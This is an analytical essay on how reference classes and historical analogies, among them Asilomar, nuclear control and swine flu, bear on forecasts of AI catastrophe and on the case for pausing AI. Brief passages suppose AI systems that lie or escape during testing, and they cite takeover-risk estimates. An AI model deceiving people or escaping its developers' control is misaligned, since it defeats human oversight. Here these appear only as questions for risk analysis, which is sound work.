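Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, have argued about how to choose a reference class for more than twenty years. In October 2005 Yudkowsky wrote on a mailing list that an outside view needs data that are close to repeated draws from one source, and that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that comparisons can be useful without meeting that standard. For example, researchers could collect predictions of events that were supposedly unlike anything else and count how many came true.

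This answer is clever because saying that a case has no reference class puts it in the class of cases people have said that about. But a list of such cases would include failed prophecies of the Second Coming as well as early predictions of the atomic bomb. In the same exchange, Yudkowsky objected that if a class isn't immediately obvious, people can't make one up and call it an outside view.

Hanson's best-known reference class contains a few large jumps in the growth rate. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, presents history as a series of abrupt transitions between economic eras. Farming communities doubled in size about every 860 years, and the modern economy doubles about every 15. He extrapolated from such jumps and expected another, after which the economy might double within weeks. He thought machine intelligence was the most likely cause.

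Yudkowsky answered in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong. He complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps serving a class that supports its own conclusion:

- One blogger put predictions of an AI-driven transformation among beliefs in the coming of a new world. He said that such beliefs had a success rate of 0%, so nothing much would happen.
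- Hanson put AI among the growth jumps, so the whole economy would speed up.
- Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would put self-improving AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human designers. People who expected things to go on roughly as before would then look far too cautious.

Whatever happened, somebody could say afterwards that it had resembled the right precedent. Yudkowsky thought the outside view works for homework because a new assignment is as similar to past ones as they are to each other. Farming and animal brains aren't that similar to each other, and neither closely resembles AI. He preferred to reason about causes, even if this gave only vague predictions.

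He had explained what he meant in *The Weak Inside View* (2008), using Moore's law, the exponential improvement of computer chips. Human engineers produced the trend, so he would not extend it past the point where minds running a million times faster took over their work. He expected progress to speed up then, though he wouldn't say by how much. A reader objected that computers were already helping to design chips without speeding up the trend, because each generation of chips was harder to design than the last. People who had bet on faster or slower progress than the graph showed had usually lost.

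Hanson thought it unfair to say he was trying to end the conversation, since he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments. He saw outside and inside views as ends of a continuum. An outside view uses surface features that many people have found useful, while an inside view uses more theoretical ideas and longer chains of reasoning. He wanted Yudkowsky to show how well ideas like "self-improving" had worked for others who had relied on them.

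This is a good demand, and it applies to Hanson too. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that the AI boom did not look different from earlier ones and that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. The boom has since gone far beyond any earlier one, so those booms were a poor reference class. Yudkowsky hasn't clearly been right either. He predicted that one system would suddenly pull ahead by improving itself, but progress so far has taken years and been spread over several companies.

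### Are big changes a reference class?

Hanson has since applied a still broader class to an AI pause. His 2026 blog post *This Time Is Always Different* places AI among the many huge changes of the past few centuries. He says most of these changes were unprecedented in some respect, and their opponents could usually describe a plausible disaster. He also says that regions where opponents blocked a change did quite badly on average. He would need concrete reasons to think AI is unusually bad before he supported stopping it.

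He considers several proposed reasons for taking AI out of the class of big changes, including that it will be smarter than people, might lie, will change society faster and will put people out of work. He disputes some of these and thinks insurance or legal liability could handle others. He doesn't see why the rest should set AI apart.

Hanson is right that being unprecedented in some way isn't enough, because nearly every big change was. But some differences matter more than others. People in a region that refused railways could see their neighbors get rich and reverse the decision. After a worldwide mistake about superintelligence, there might be no other region to learn from, and during a worldwide pause, there would be none to show what the pause was holding back. Hanson's record consists of regional blocks, so it is weak evidence about either a worldwide mistake or a worldwide pause.

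His class also leaves out changes that people stopped before they became big. If opponents tend to win when the danger is obvious, the changes that went ahead will look safer than the full set of proposed changes.

Hanson argues that no committee empowered to hold back a change until it seemed good has ever then let it through, and that people have typically blocked such changes indefinitely. This is too strong, because the scientists at Asilomar ended the halt on recombinant DNA experiments once they had agreed on precautions, although those experiments were a much smaller change than AI.

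Part of his view doesn't depend on a reference class. He regards AIs as humanity's descendants and thinks people should accept that descendants will differ from them and win conflicts with them. Better statistics wouldn't persuade someone who wants humans to stay in charge.

### Should people stop saying "outside view"?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, once urged people to use the outside view far more, but by 2021 he had changed his mind. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, he proposed dropping the term because people were using it for reference classes, trends, surveys of experts, gut feelings about what sounds weird and much else. He estimated that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He had heard people describe one well-known model of when advanced AI would arrive as both an outside view and an inside view.

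His main worry was that people extend the good reputation of reference class forecasting to methods that don't deserve it. When somebody called an event unlikely "on the outside view", he would ask what they meant. Sometimes they had a dataset, and sometimes they just thought the idea sounded like science fiction. He wanted people to name the method they were using. He also distinguished reference classes from analogies, which have to meet lower standards.

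By this standard, Belrose's argument that societies don't pause most new technologies is closer to a rough starting estimate, or prior, than to a reference class forecast, because nobody has counted the technologies. Hanson's four growth jumps are somewhere between a very small reference class and an analogy.

A critical reviewer on LessWrong still found the distinction between inside and outside views useful. The reviewer wrote that people also misuse words like "truth" and "capitalism", yet nobody proposes giving those up, and that it would be enough to ask people what they mean. Kokotajlo called this milder proposal very sensible but stood by his own, which was to stop using the phrase "outside view". The milder proposal seems better, because somebody who drops the phrase can still hide a hunch behind the word "prior".

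### Does AI extinction have a reference class?

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor went further than Yudkowsky, arguing in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasts of extinction from AI have no usable reference class. They described the usefulness of a reference class as "a matter of degree, not kind". Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one, while estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data used, which is good enough for an insurer.

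Reference classes are harder to choose for political events. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has noted that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor thought human extinction caused by AI was even less like any familiar event. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought those cases gave no evidence about whether anybody will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

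They contrasted this with asteroids. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how their frequency falls as size increases. They can use physics to extend this pattern to impacts large enough to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory connecting small AI accidents to extinction.

Without a reference class or a theory, forecasters rely on judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters, people chosen for their record on other questions, spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterward, the middle half of the experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

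Track records can't easily show who is right, because a forecaster could exaggerate tiny risks for a whole career without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. They calculated that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the other is better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

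Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should not restrict AI development based on such forecasts. One reader replied that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor said that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident of the first claim, let alone the second. They explained in a footnote that they had examined only the reasons why forecasts might be too high, because the burden of evidence is on people who want to limit freedom. That principle is a choice about what to presume by default, and it doesn't follow from the lack of a reference class.

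Another reader asked what the probability should assume. For an asteroid, scientists can estimate the risk if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such clean baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. Forecasters would need to compare a pause with a particular level of safety work, and they seldom say which level they have in mind.

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, defended the numbers in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She wrote that nuclear escalation has no clear reference class either, but people still have to think about it. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. By 11 February it was about 70%, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. These forecasts are a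 good example of numbers helping in a confusing situation, although invasions are far more common than extinctions.

She also imagined a person who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of a particular AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%. If the attack happened, this person might raise the chance of extinction to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack and a one in a thousand chance of extinction after it already imply a one in 100,000 chance of extinction, ten times the person's original estimate. But the error supports her case, because nobody could have caught it if she had written "very unlikely" and "somewhat less unlikely".

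### Choosing a class more honestly

The easiest way to guard against reference class tennis is to write down the rule for what belongs in a class before looking up how the cases turned out. A rule might be "every technology that a national academy of sciences warned about between 1950 and 2000". This works less well with famous cases such as asbestos, because everybody already knows how they turned out and can choose a rule that includes them. Opponents could agree on the rule, or use a list that somebody else made for another purpose, as Mazur did with public controversies. Either approach would prevent people from picking the members to suit a conclusion, though neither would make the class relevant to AI.

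Another remedy is to report several classes. *Model Combination and Adjustment* is associated with a small change of wording that fits this well, from "the outside view" to "an outside view". Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, did it for AI that is more capable than people. His estimates of the chance of human extinction over 50 years included these:

| Class | Lowest | Highest | Main weakness he noted |
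|---|---|---|---|
| Species facing a newly dominant species | 0% | 67% | AI may not cause extinctions the way animals do |
| Other alleged threats of human extinction | 0% | 0.056% | AI can pursue goals, unlike an asteroid |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% | 6.33% | Which inventions count is subjective |

Combining his classes in different ways gave estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He thought this was enough to show that worrying about AI doesn't depend on a tiny probability, but most of his classes didn't support a probability of extinction above 50%.

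The estimates of extinction risk from earlier inventions depend entirely on a statistical assumption and the number of inventions counted. No invention has killed everyone, so the observed rate is zero. Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical starting point that in effect adds half an extinction and half a survival to the record. This gives an estimate of 0.5 divided by 81, or about 0.6%, if the record contains 80 past inventions, and about 6% if it contains seven.

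Freitas-Groff accepted that people can keep countering one reference class with another, but didn't think this made the classes useless. A table like his lets readers see which class somebody must rely on to reach a high or low figure. For example, people who give more weight to what humans did to other animals should be more worried about AI. Readers can't see this if a forecaster reports only an average. The method of combining the classes can also affect the estimate nearly as much as the choice of classes. In the invented example, the ordinary average of 1%, 10% and 50% is about 20%, while the geometric average, which multiplies the rates and takes the cube root, is about 8%. Pooling all the cases gives 9 disasters out of 254, or 3.5%, if no case is on two lists.

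Forecasters can also weight each class by how relevant it is. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested a prompt that asked language models for several reference classes weighted by how informative they were. Mentioning base rates helped the models only slightly. But the test questions were about fairly ordinary events, and in forecasts about AI the important part is deciding what makes a class informative.

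The best test of a reference class's relevance is whether the causes of its outcomes are also present in the new case. Consumer products mostly hurt people after they go on sale, so their safety record is a poor guide to the risk from an AI model that might escape during testing. The record of technologies whose makers gave warnings is more relevant if the makers know things that outsiders don't than if they are advertising how powerful their product is. Judging this requires an inside view, which many people hoped a reference class would let them avoid. Still, whether makers have private knowledge is easier to settle than whether AI is "really" a consumer product.

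The remaining remedy is to test classes on past cases. An insurer can group a million drivers by age, city or type of car and see which grouping best predicts next year's accidents. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, a 2025 paper in the journal Philosophy of Science, argues that having many predictions to make reduces the problem, because statistical tools can then find groupings that work well overall. These tools can't find the right class for a single case, such as the decision whether to pause AI.

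People could still test their classes on smaller questions about AI, such as how soon models will pass a benchmark or how many jobs will change. Hickman agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that such forecasts are worth making. Anyone whose preferred class keeps leading to wrong forecasts should trust it less, but a good record on small questions is harder to interpret. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Hickman would answer that predicting AI progress is much closer to predicting AI catastrophe than predicting elections is to predicting an alien landing. She is probably right, but a forecaster can know how fast AI will improve and still have no idea whether people will be able to control it.

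## When does a single historical analogy support a policy?

Most people who argue about an AI pause pick one case, such as Asilomar or the atomic bomb, and expect AI to go the same way, without ever counting cases. This can be good reasoning, but because an analogy rests on only one or a few cases, it depends on knowing what caused the outcome and whether the same causes are present in the new case. A base rate can be useful even if nobody knows why the cases turned out as they did.

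A single well-chosen case can be better evidence than a large reference class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes how the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds against spasms in 1934 when one of them made mice curl their tails into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that the compound, meperidine, would also relieve pain, and it did. Few new compounds are good painkillers, so the base rate would have given him little reason to expect this. The curled tails were better evidence because they suggested that the drug was probably acting on the body in the same way as morphine.

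### Shared causes and shared appearances

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set out what a good scientific analogy needs, using terms that the economist John Maynard Keynes had introduced in 1921. The positive analogy is the known similarities between two cases, and the negative analogy is the known differences. The neutral analogy is the known features of the old case that may or may not be true of the new one. In the analogy between Asilomar and AI, one known similarity is that researchers themselves raised the alarm. One known difference is that AI companies already sell the products they would have to stop improving. Whether AI researchers could stop and then resume safely is part of the neutral analogy, and the argument from Asilomar is an attempt to show that they could.

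A longer list of similarities does not necessarily make an argument better. John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, there is a 90% chance that they agree in the next one. But nobody knows how to count properties, and the person making the comparison chooses which ones to list. Some similarities also have no bearing on whether a pause would work. For example, gene splicing and AI were both debated at the Asilomar conference center, where the Future of Life Institute held a meeting on AI in 2017.

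Hesse therefore required a causal connection between the known similarities and the feature being inferred. She also rejected an analogy if an essential cause in the old case was missing from the new one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled electricity in the laboratory, including its color and smell, and guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He had no theory connecting the twelve similarities to the thirteenth, but he was right. He could also test his guess with an experiment, which is much harder to do with a worldwide pause.

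In the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory of structure mapping, people make analogies by matching the relations between things, largely ignoring what the things look like. For example, voltage drives current through a wire much as pressure drives water through a pipe. Once people have matched some relations, they infer that others carry over too. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) reports that people prefer to match whole systems of connected causes rather than isolated facts.

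A close structural match can still mislead. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that Mars might support life. Mars today is frozen too, so it matches those lakes better than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But ancient Mars is more likely to have supported life, because the cold that makes today's Mars a closer match also makes life harder.

In 2010, the philosopher Paul Bartha proposed a test that avoids this mistake. The test requires explaining exactly how the shared features produced the outcome in the old case, then checking whether any feature that mattered there is known to be missing from the new one. Other differences can be ignored. If an argument passes, its conclusion is plausible enough to investigate, but Bartha did not claim that passing gives the conclusion a probability. A good analogy can therefore be a reason to take a policy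 seriously, and it can refute the claim that something has never happened, but it cannot establish how likely the policy is to succeed.

### Testing the Asilomar argument

One argument is that scientists paused gene splicing and then resumed it safely, so AI researchers can do the same. Scientists obeyed the moratorium, and the research that followed did no known harm. These two outcomes had different causes, so the analogy to AI needs to be tested separately for each.

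The moratorium on gene splicing probably did little to make later research safe. In the late 1970s, American government scientists gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a virus that causes tumors in mice, and found that the mice rarely or never became infected. If gene splicing was that safe, it would have been safe without a moratorium. The argument therefore fails Bartha's first step and gives no reason to expect that pausing AI would make AI safe.

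Opponents of a pause cannot conclude from the gene-splicing case alone that fears about AI will prove exaggerated too. Gene-spliced bacteria were fairly harmless partly because they were laboratory strains that survive poorly elsewhere. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to build systems that work well in the outside world.

The other half of the argument is about why researchers obeyed the moratorium. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the American research organization RAND, attributes its success to a small community of researchers who shared norms and broadly agreed about the risks. They kept the discussion narrow and technical and could rely on trusted bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences to coordinate a response. Even the five Soviet scientists at the conference joined the consensus. It probably also helped that one agency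 funded much of the work and that no industry yet depended on it.

| What probably made the moratorium hold | Is it true of frontier AI? |
|---|---|
| Few people had to agree | Partly: a handful of companies lead, but rivals are close behind |
| They broadly agreed about the risk | No: experts' estimates of extinction risk differ enormously |
| The question was narrow and technical | No: it includes jobs, military power and who should control AI |
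| Waiting cost them little | No: companies could lose customers and their lead |
| One funder had leverage over many of them | No: the leading companies raise their own money |
| A body they trusted could set the rules | Partly: several could try, but none has that standing with every developer |

A case where these factors were missing can help show whether they mattered. Vermeer uses the editing of human embryos, where the research community was larger, the commercial interests were bigger and people disagreed about ethics as well as safety. Scientists again called for restraint, but He Jiankui edited embryos anyway, and colleagues who knew about it did not stop him. The contrast supports Vermeer's explanation only weakly, because several things had changed at once and nearly every other scientist held back. For AI, one exception might defeat the purpose of a pause.

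The argument is stronger for a more modest policy. There may be fewer leading AI companies than there were laboratories able to splice genes in 1974, and the companies could define a few dangerous experiments as precisely as the gene splicers did. Asilomar is therefore a better precedent for a short halt to one kind of work, such as using the newest models to train their successors, than for stopping all frontier training. Governments could also use the law to supply some of the causes of the 1974 halt that are missing for AI. A licence, for example, could give a regulator the leverage that grants gave the funding agency. That might work, but the evidence for it would have to come from cases of licensing, since the scientists in 1974 stopped voluntarily.

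Vermeer expected a moratorium on AI to fail unless people agreed about the risks, and noted that even many signatories of the 2023 letter had ignored it. He thought an incident that made the danger obvious to the public might change the outcome. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a modest test of this. It helped persuade Amodei that companies should slow down, but has not produced a moratorium.

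### How people pick their precedents

People often think of a precedent because it looks like the present case. Gentner describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino, who asked people to argue for a course of action by comparing the situation to something else. Each situation shared its underlying structure with a film the participants had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, but only 30% did when it lacked that resemblance, although the film was just as relevant. Experts are better at noticing hidden similarities in their own field, but a specialist in AI may know little about the history of arms control.

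Irrelevant details can also affect what people recommend. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested this in three experiments, published as *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). In two of them, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated imaginary players, and gave higher ratings when the description included a meaningless comparison with a professional in the same position. In the third, 42 politics students advised on an imaginary international crisis. Small details recalled either the Second World War or Vietnam, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars or in small boats. These details were irrelevant to what the United States should do, but students who read the Second World War version favored stronger intervention. Because the samples were small, the experiments are better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

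Real officials can make a similar mistake with far more at stake. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used government documents and interviews to study why the United States sent large ground forces to Vietnam in 1965. He argued that officials relied above all on a comparison with the Korean War. Fighting had saved South Korea, so they thought it could save South Vietnam. But China had joined that war when American troops approached its border, so the same comparison also led President Johnson to limit the war in Vietnam by rejecting the harshest plans for attacking the North.

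George Ball, a senior official at the State Department, had pointed out the differences in 1964. South Korea had a stable government and faced an open invasion. South Vietnam's government kept changing, and many of its enemies were already inside the country. These differences pass Bartha's test of relevance because they concern what made the Korean intervention work. Ball thought France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a closer analogy, but he did not persuade his colleagues.

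The comparison with Korea probably influenced officials' decision to fight in Vietnam, rather than only justifying a decision they had already made. Khong's best evidence is that they also compared Vietnam to Korea in private, where they had less need to impress the public. However, he could not test what they would have decided in 1965 without the comparison.

The historian Ernest May found in 1973 that policymakers tend to use the first comparison that comes to mind without testing it. According to The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?*, officials get most of their comparisons from their own experience and from memories others have passed on to them. Anthony Eden, who had been a British minister in the 1930s, thought of Munich when Egypt took over the Suez Canal in 1956. He sent troops, and soon had to withdraw them.

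Politics also affects which analogy people choose. When Schuman and Corning asked Americans which earlier war Iraq resembled, 84% of Democrats chose Vietnam but only 41% of Republicans did. Most Republicans supported the invasion, so many people probably chose the war that matched their opinion of the Iraq war. Shulman (2025) notes that sceptical audiences can reject an analogy by emphasizing the differences between the cases, which always exist.

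### Do comparisons change anyone's mind?

The best-known evidence that metaphors can influence which policies people prefer comes from five experiments Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky published in 2011. In the first, 485 people read about rising crime in an imaginary city. Everyone saw the same statistics, but some read that crime was a beast preying on the city and others that it was a virus infecting it. About three quarters of those who read the beast version proposed more policing or punishment, compared with 56% of those who read the virus version. Hardly anyone thought the metaphor had influenced them.

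Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers could not reproduce this result in four experiments published in 2014. They added a version with no metaphor, and in two of the experiments asked for people's opinions both before and after reading. People became keener on enforcement after reading about crime, whichever version they got. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion about crime had shifted since their original work, and reported new experiments in which the metaphor did have an effect. A single word may sometimes change what people want done, but the original gap of almost 20 percentage points is not a reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

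Historical lessons have had small effects on people's predictions. In *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022) gave participants an explanation of the Second World War that blamed either the harsh Treaty of Versailles or appeasement at Munich. Participants then read that the United States had been either tough or conciliatory in nuclear talks with Iran, and predicted what Iran would do. If the lesson mattered, those who read the Munich version should have been more pessimistic about conciliation.

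Among 132 students in Belgium, the historical lesson they had read seemed to matter. On a scale from −100 to 100, those who had read about Versailles were about 20 points more hopeful when the United States was conciliatory, while those who had read about Munich were about 4 points less hopeful. But in a repeat with 392 British adults, conciliation made people 6 or 7 points more hopeful whichever lesson they had read.

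Across four studies, Ghilani and colleagues found that reading the lesson that fits the case made people's predictions gloomier by an average of 0.08 standard deviations. At that size, someone who has read the lesson will make a gloomier prediction than someone who has not about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among people who knew less than average about the current situation, the effect was 0.24 standard deviations, or about 57% of the time. If this applies to AI, historical comparisons will most influence people who know little about it, including many voters and some legislators.

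Leaders can gain support for a decision by defending it with a historical analogy. In *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) ran three survey experiments with 4,444 Americans in total. When an imaginary president justified a foreign policy with a historical analogy, the share of people who thought it was the best strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher than without one. Analogies worked better than appeals to gut feeling, but no better than other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice. So history probably has no unique power to persuade, but a bad analogy could still win a politician some support.

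These experiments were not about AI, but Pranav Khadpe and colleagues tested comparisons for AI in 2020. They told 260 people that they would be working with a chatbot, and compared it to characters such as a toddler or a trained professional. The chatbot was always secretly played by a human. People liked it better afterwards when the comparison made it sound less competent, presumably because it exceeded their expectations. This shows that a comparison can change how people judge an AI system they have used, but it is weak evidence about whether comparing AI to a medicine or a bomb would change how they vote.

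### What Neustadt and May would do

May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt taught officials at Harvard how to use history, and turned the course into a book, *Thinking in Time* (1986). They advised officials to write down what is known, unclear and presumed about the present situation, and only then to list how each comparison that has come to mind is like the present and how it differs. The lists fit easily on one sheet of paper, and making them leaves officials less likely to accept a favorite analogy without noticing that they have.

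One of their main examples was the 1976 swine flu vaccination program. Officials knew that one soldier at Fort Dix had died, that others had caught the virus from each other, and that it was related to the 1918 flu. It was unclear whether the virus had spread beyond the base or how dangerous it was. Many officials presumed it would return in the autumn, and some feared it would be as deadly as in 1918.

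The virus was obviously similar in type to the 1918 virus, but conditions had changed. For example, antibiotics could now treat the pneumonia that often follows flu, and no world war was crowding sick soldiers into camps and ships. These differences didn't prove that the country was safe, but they made 1918 look more like a worst case than a likely outcome.

Neustadt and May drew another lesson from Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the committee that advised the government. He asked what evidence would change his colleagues' minds about vaccinating everyone immediately instead of making the vaccine and storing it. If anyone had pursued the question, they might have noticed that making the vaccine and injecting it were separate decisions, and that the injections could wait for another outbreak.

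"Alexander's question" is especially useful for an AI pause, because the answer is a condition for ending it. Opponents of a pause should also be able to say what evidence would make them stop opposing it.

Neustadt and May tested their advice mainly on past decisions whose outcomes they already knew. The important difference between 1918 and 1976 is easy to see once we know that no epidemic came in 1976. Their method takes so little effort that it is still worth using, but the swine flu case does not show how often it would have led officials to a better decision.

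### Four technologies and fifty-five comparisons

Comparing AI with several technologies reduces the temptation to rely on one. Vermeer examined four that people were already proposing as models for governing AI, and scored them on features that affect how governments can control them:

| Technology | Serious security or safety risk | Civilian and military uses | Hard for newcomers to develop | Physical parts that governments can control |
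|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

He concluded that the right model depends on how AI develops. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that inspectors can monitor, governments could borrow from nuclear control. If it poses little risk, they could leave most decisions to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous but easy to build, he preferred the approach taken to genetic engineering, and warned against repeating the fight over encryption.

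More than one of these possibilities could be true. A government could need something like nuclear controls for training new frontier models and a different policy for open models that people can already copy.

Some of the scores are debatable. Vermeer treats biological weapons as a separate subject because an international norm forbids them, so genetic engineering gets a "no" for military uses. A reader worried about engineered diseases would score genetic engineering differently and find it closer to AI. Vermeer also chose technologies that influential people were already using as models, so he would have left out a better match that nobody was promoting.

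Vermeer's account of encryption includes an episode from before the export battles of the 1990s. In the 1970s the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop the government's science agency from funding research on codes. It failed and angered academics and Congress. In 1979 it began talking openly to universities, which agreed to let it review some research for national security risks, within limits. The agreement weakened as businesses came to need encryption and felt excluded from officials' decisions. Vermeer attributes the weakening to the loss of consensus. But encryption was also becoming more valuable, so restraint might have become harder even if officials had kept talking to everyone.

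Maas, who collected the cases of technological restraint, also listed 55 comparisons for AI in a 2023 review, *AI is Like…*. They include a brain, a tool, a weapon and an alien mind. He sorted them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it does or what effects it has. He thought such comparisons influence law at several stages, from deciding what counts as a problem to deciding court cases, and he wanted people to use them more carefully rather than give them up.

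Many of these comparisons cannot support a historical argument. Nobody has met an alien mind, so there is no outcome to explain or apply to AI. Fire has a long history, but no record survives of anyone trying to pause it. Such comparisons may still help a person imagine what AI is like, but anyone who uses one to argue for or against a pause needs separate reasons.

### Can a bad match be useful?

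Hatz argued, against critics of the nuclear comparison, that researchers can learn from it without a close match. Her review cites a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines features of arms races and of companies competing for a patent. They found that investing in safety can increase total risk, because developers who feel safer may release less mature systems sooner. The idea came partly from the Cold War, but readers can check the reasoning and look for the same behavior in AI companies without deciding whether AI resembles nuclear weapons.

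Some nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound, so they searched the colors of that light for the patterns that musical notes make. They were wrong, and quantum theory eventually explained the colors differently. But the analogy gave them something definite to look for, and they learned something when the patterns did not fit.

A historical case that poorly matches the present one can still suggest an idea or a warning to test in another way. It cannot be the evidence that a policy will work, because the causes that produced the original outcome may be missing. People rarely keep these uses separate. A researcher may mention Asilomar only to show that scientists have paused before, and a politician may then cite it as proof that a pause would be safe.

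A bad comparison is also easier to reject in physics than in politics. Physicists could measure thousands of spectral lines and stop comparing atoms to tuning forks when the measurements did not fit. A worldwide AI pause based on Asilomar would produce only one result. If the pause collapsed, supporters could blame how governments ran it and keep using the comparison.

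## What should be done when the reference classes disagree?

A government deciding whether to pause AI can't wait for everyone to agree on a precedent or reference class, so it needs a rule that works while people still disagree. The invented household device is a simple case for testing such a rule, because its three reference classes gave disaster rates of 1%, 10% and 50%.

### A rule with four numbers

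The threshold for waiting given at the start assumed that waiting prevents the harm. A pause may remove only part of the risk, so a better rule uses four numbers:

- *p* is the chance of disaster without a pause.
- *e* is the share of that risk that the pause removes.
- *L* is the loss if the disaster happens.
- *C* is the cost of pausing.

Going ahead has an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Pausing costs *C* and leaves a smaller chance of disaster, so its expected loss is *C* + *p* × (1 − *e*) × *L*. Pausing is the better choice when its expected loss is smaller, which simplifies to

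*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose a pause would halve the risk, a disaster would cost 100 units and the pause would cost 3. Pausing is then worthwhile if *p* is above 3 / (0.5 × 100), or 6%. If the true rate is 1%, pausing saves 0.5 units on average and costs 3, so the company should release the device. At 10% pausing saves 5 units and at 50% it saves 25, so the company should pause in either case.

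A forecaster who sees some merit in all three classes can take a weighted average. Here are two forecasters who weight them slightly differently:

| Class | Rate | First forecaster's weight | Adds to *p* | Second forecaster's weight | Adds to *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New consumer technologies (200 cases) | 1% | 0.7 | 0.7% | 0.8 | 0.8% |
| Restricted after warnings (50 cases) | 10% | 0.2 | 2.0% | 0.15 | 1.5% |
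| Makers warned of catastrophe (4 cases) | 50% | 0.1 | 5.0% | 0.05 | 2.5% |
| Total | | | 7.7% | | 4.8% |

The first forecaster pauses and the second goes ahead, although they rank the classes in the same order and their weights are close.

Both forecasters give the least weight to the class with four cases, yet it contributes more than half of each total. The totals are fragile because this class's 50% rate is uncertain. If one of its two disasters had another cause, the rate would be 25%, and the first forecaster's total would fall to 5.2%, below the threshold. If a historian found a third disaster among the four cases, the second forecaster's total would rise to just over 6%. The 95% interval for this class ran from 7% to 93%, which would put the first forecaster's total between 3.4% and 12%.

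This fragility matters a great deal if the forecasters could learn more before deciding. If they have to decide today and can never reconsider, it doesn't change the answer, because the rule uses only their best estimate of *p*.

### What the rule leaves out

One company's pause can shift risk to a less careful competitor. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% and the pause halves it to 5%, but the competitor catches up and adds 4 percentage points. The total is then 9%, so the pause has removed only a tenth of the risk, and the threshold for pausing rises from 6% to 30%. If the competitor adds 6 points instead, the pause makes a disaster more likely, so it isn't justified at any value of *p*.

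The rule also adds up losses regardless of who bears them. A company that pauses bears most of the cost itself, but if its product causes a disaster, most of the victims are other people. The company can't lose more than it has, even if the disaster destroys it. If it bears all 3 units of the cost and only 1 of the 100 units of loss, its own threshold is 600%, so it would never pause out of self-interest.

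Finally, a single figure for *L* is the same for one loss of 100 units as for a hundred losses of one unit. People can learn from the first few small losses and prevent the rest, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction. Pausing can also cause irreversible harm, such as when a patient dies before a cure arrives.

### The value of waiting to learn

Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Suppose a company has a device with a 5% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it gains 20 units if it is safe and loses 100 if it is dangerous. The company can release it now, or test it for a year, losing 2 units, and then decide.

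| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 100 | 14 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 14 − 2 | 12 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 0.95 × 20 − 2 | 17 |
| Wait for a test that catches half of dangerous devices | 0.95 × 20 − 0.025 × 100 − 2 | 14.5 |
| Wait for a test that also rejects a tenth of safe devices | 0.95 × 0.9 × 20 − 0.025 × 100 − 2 | 12.6 |

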